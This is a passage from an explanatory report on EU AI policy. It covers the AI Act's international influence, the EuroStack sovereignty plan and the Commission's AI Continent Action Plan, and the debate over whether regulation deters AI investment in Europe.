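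Some evidence suggests that the AI Act has had such an effect. The description of a May 2026 conference panel, CPDP's *The AI Act* (2026), notes that other legislators have endorsed the Act's risk-based approach and its protection of fundamental rights, but that putting these into practice has been harder. South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, likewise places extra duties on "high-impact" uses. But the 2026 amendment makes the Act a less convincing model, because a government that copied the 2024 text would have copied deadlines the EU later abandoned.

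The rules for general-purpose models may have more influence abroad, since they apply directly to foreign companies. An American provider that wants to sell in the EU must answer the AI Office's questions about how it tests its models, and it is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for Europe. These rules are also the most likely to cause conflict with Washington. Digital Watch warned in January that strict enforcement could hit American companies and worsen transatlantic tensions over digital regulation.

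### EuroStack and the AI Continent Action Plan

The most powerful of these models come from American companies, and many European businesses run their software on American cloud services. In January 2025 Nikolay joined a panel on this dependence at DLD Munich, a technology conference. The panel discussed EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure from chips and cloud computing to AI. DLD's *Sovereignty and Competitiveness* (2025) lists the other speakers as Francesca Bria, an economist who leads the EuroStack project, and Niko Mohr, an executive at the German industrial group Friedhelm Loh. Marc Al-Hames of the media company Hubert Burda Media moderated. DLD's written pages do not report what Nikolay, Mohr or Al-Hames said, and her presence is not evidence that she supported the plan.

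Bria's views are much better documented. In an interview for DLD's *Meet the EuroStack*, she said Europe imports 80% of its digital services and that three American companies hold 70% of the cloud market. She argued that a continent in that position cannot freely choose its partners. She wanted public bodies to follow a "Europe first policy" when they buy technology, but did not want to cut Europe off from trade. In her view, European companies already make good products but lack the investment and customers to grow. Bria, Timmers and Gernone's *EuroStack* (2025), a report published that February, sets out the plan.

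They put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. Bria called this small, since Microsoft alone was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure in one year. But her comparison also shows how hard it would be to catch up, because €30 billion a year for the whole of Europe, spread over chips, cloud and much else, is less than half of what Microsoft was spending on AI.

Critics of EuroStack say that Europe cannot afford it, that it would duplicate what already exists, and that European businesses would get worse products at higher prices. A newsletter post by escapeforward, in *Again*, relays these objections and replies that the EuroStack Industry Initiative, a group of companies behind the idea, does not hold the position these critics attack. The post presents EuroStack as an industrial project. A public buyer that must choose a European cloud service gives a start-up its first large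 customer, but taxpayers bear the cost if the service is worse.

The Commission published its own plan, the AI Continent Action Plan, in April 2025, three months after the panel. It is narrower than EuroStack, concentrating on AI. Start-ups would get access to public supercomputers through "AI factories", and much larger "gigafactories" would be used to train the most advanced models. The plan is also meant to make data easier to share across borders, train more specialists, encourage companies to use AI, and help them comply with the AI Act. The main difference is that Bria also wants to guarantee customers for European developers, whereas the Action Plan mostly gives them more resources.

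The Commission has since moved some way towards Bria's position. In May 2026 Virkkunen said a coming package on technological sovereignty would define a "sovereign cloud" that keeps sensitive data in Europe, and would promote open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President European Commission*. The sense of urgency has also grown. In November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China on AI, according to Euronews's *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

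### Whether regulation deters investment

Some critics think Europe's own laws are a large part of the problem. In *Intereconomics*, Finger calculated that the ten largest American AI companies were worth about 19 times as much as the ten largest European ones. He argued that Europe had focused on its concerns about AI while American companies focused on growth, and that the AI Act made it harder for European businesses to compete. Compliance costs support his argument. Documenting and testing a system costs much the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so the burden is heaviest for the start-ups that Europe wants to attract.

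Nikolay's superior, Roberto Viola, has shown some sympathy for this view. He told an industry conference that there would be "no new regulation coming from DG Connect in the next five years", according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

The best counterargument is that regulation can create a market large enough to invest in. Digital Watch's *Is Europe's Tech Sovereignty Feasible?* (2026) recounts a World Economic Forum discussion in January 2026 at which Virkkunen and several company heads identified fragmentation as a main barrier to growth, because start-ups struggle to operate across Europe's internal borders. A single AI law is cheaper to follow than 27 national ones. Other rules can more directly help European firms compete. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, limits how the largest platforms can use their power against smaller rivals.

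Supporters of regulation can also point to other causes of the gap, such as shortages of chips and capital, which repealing the AI Act would not fix. *AI and EU global competitiveness*, a 2025 presentation published by the EU advisory body EESC, estimated that the EU had under 10% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and that half of its late-stage investment came from outside the EU. About 12% of Europeans with AI doctorates moved to the United States within five years.

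Finger's comparison is weak evidence against the Act in particular. America's largest technology companies built most of their lead before the Act came into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Act could still discourage future investment, since investors consider the rules a company will face in a few years.
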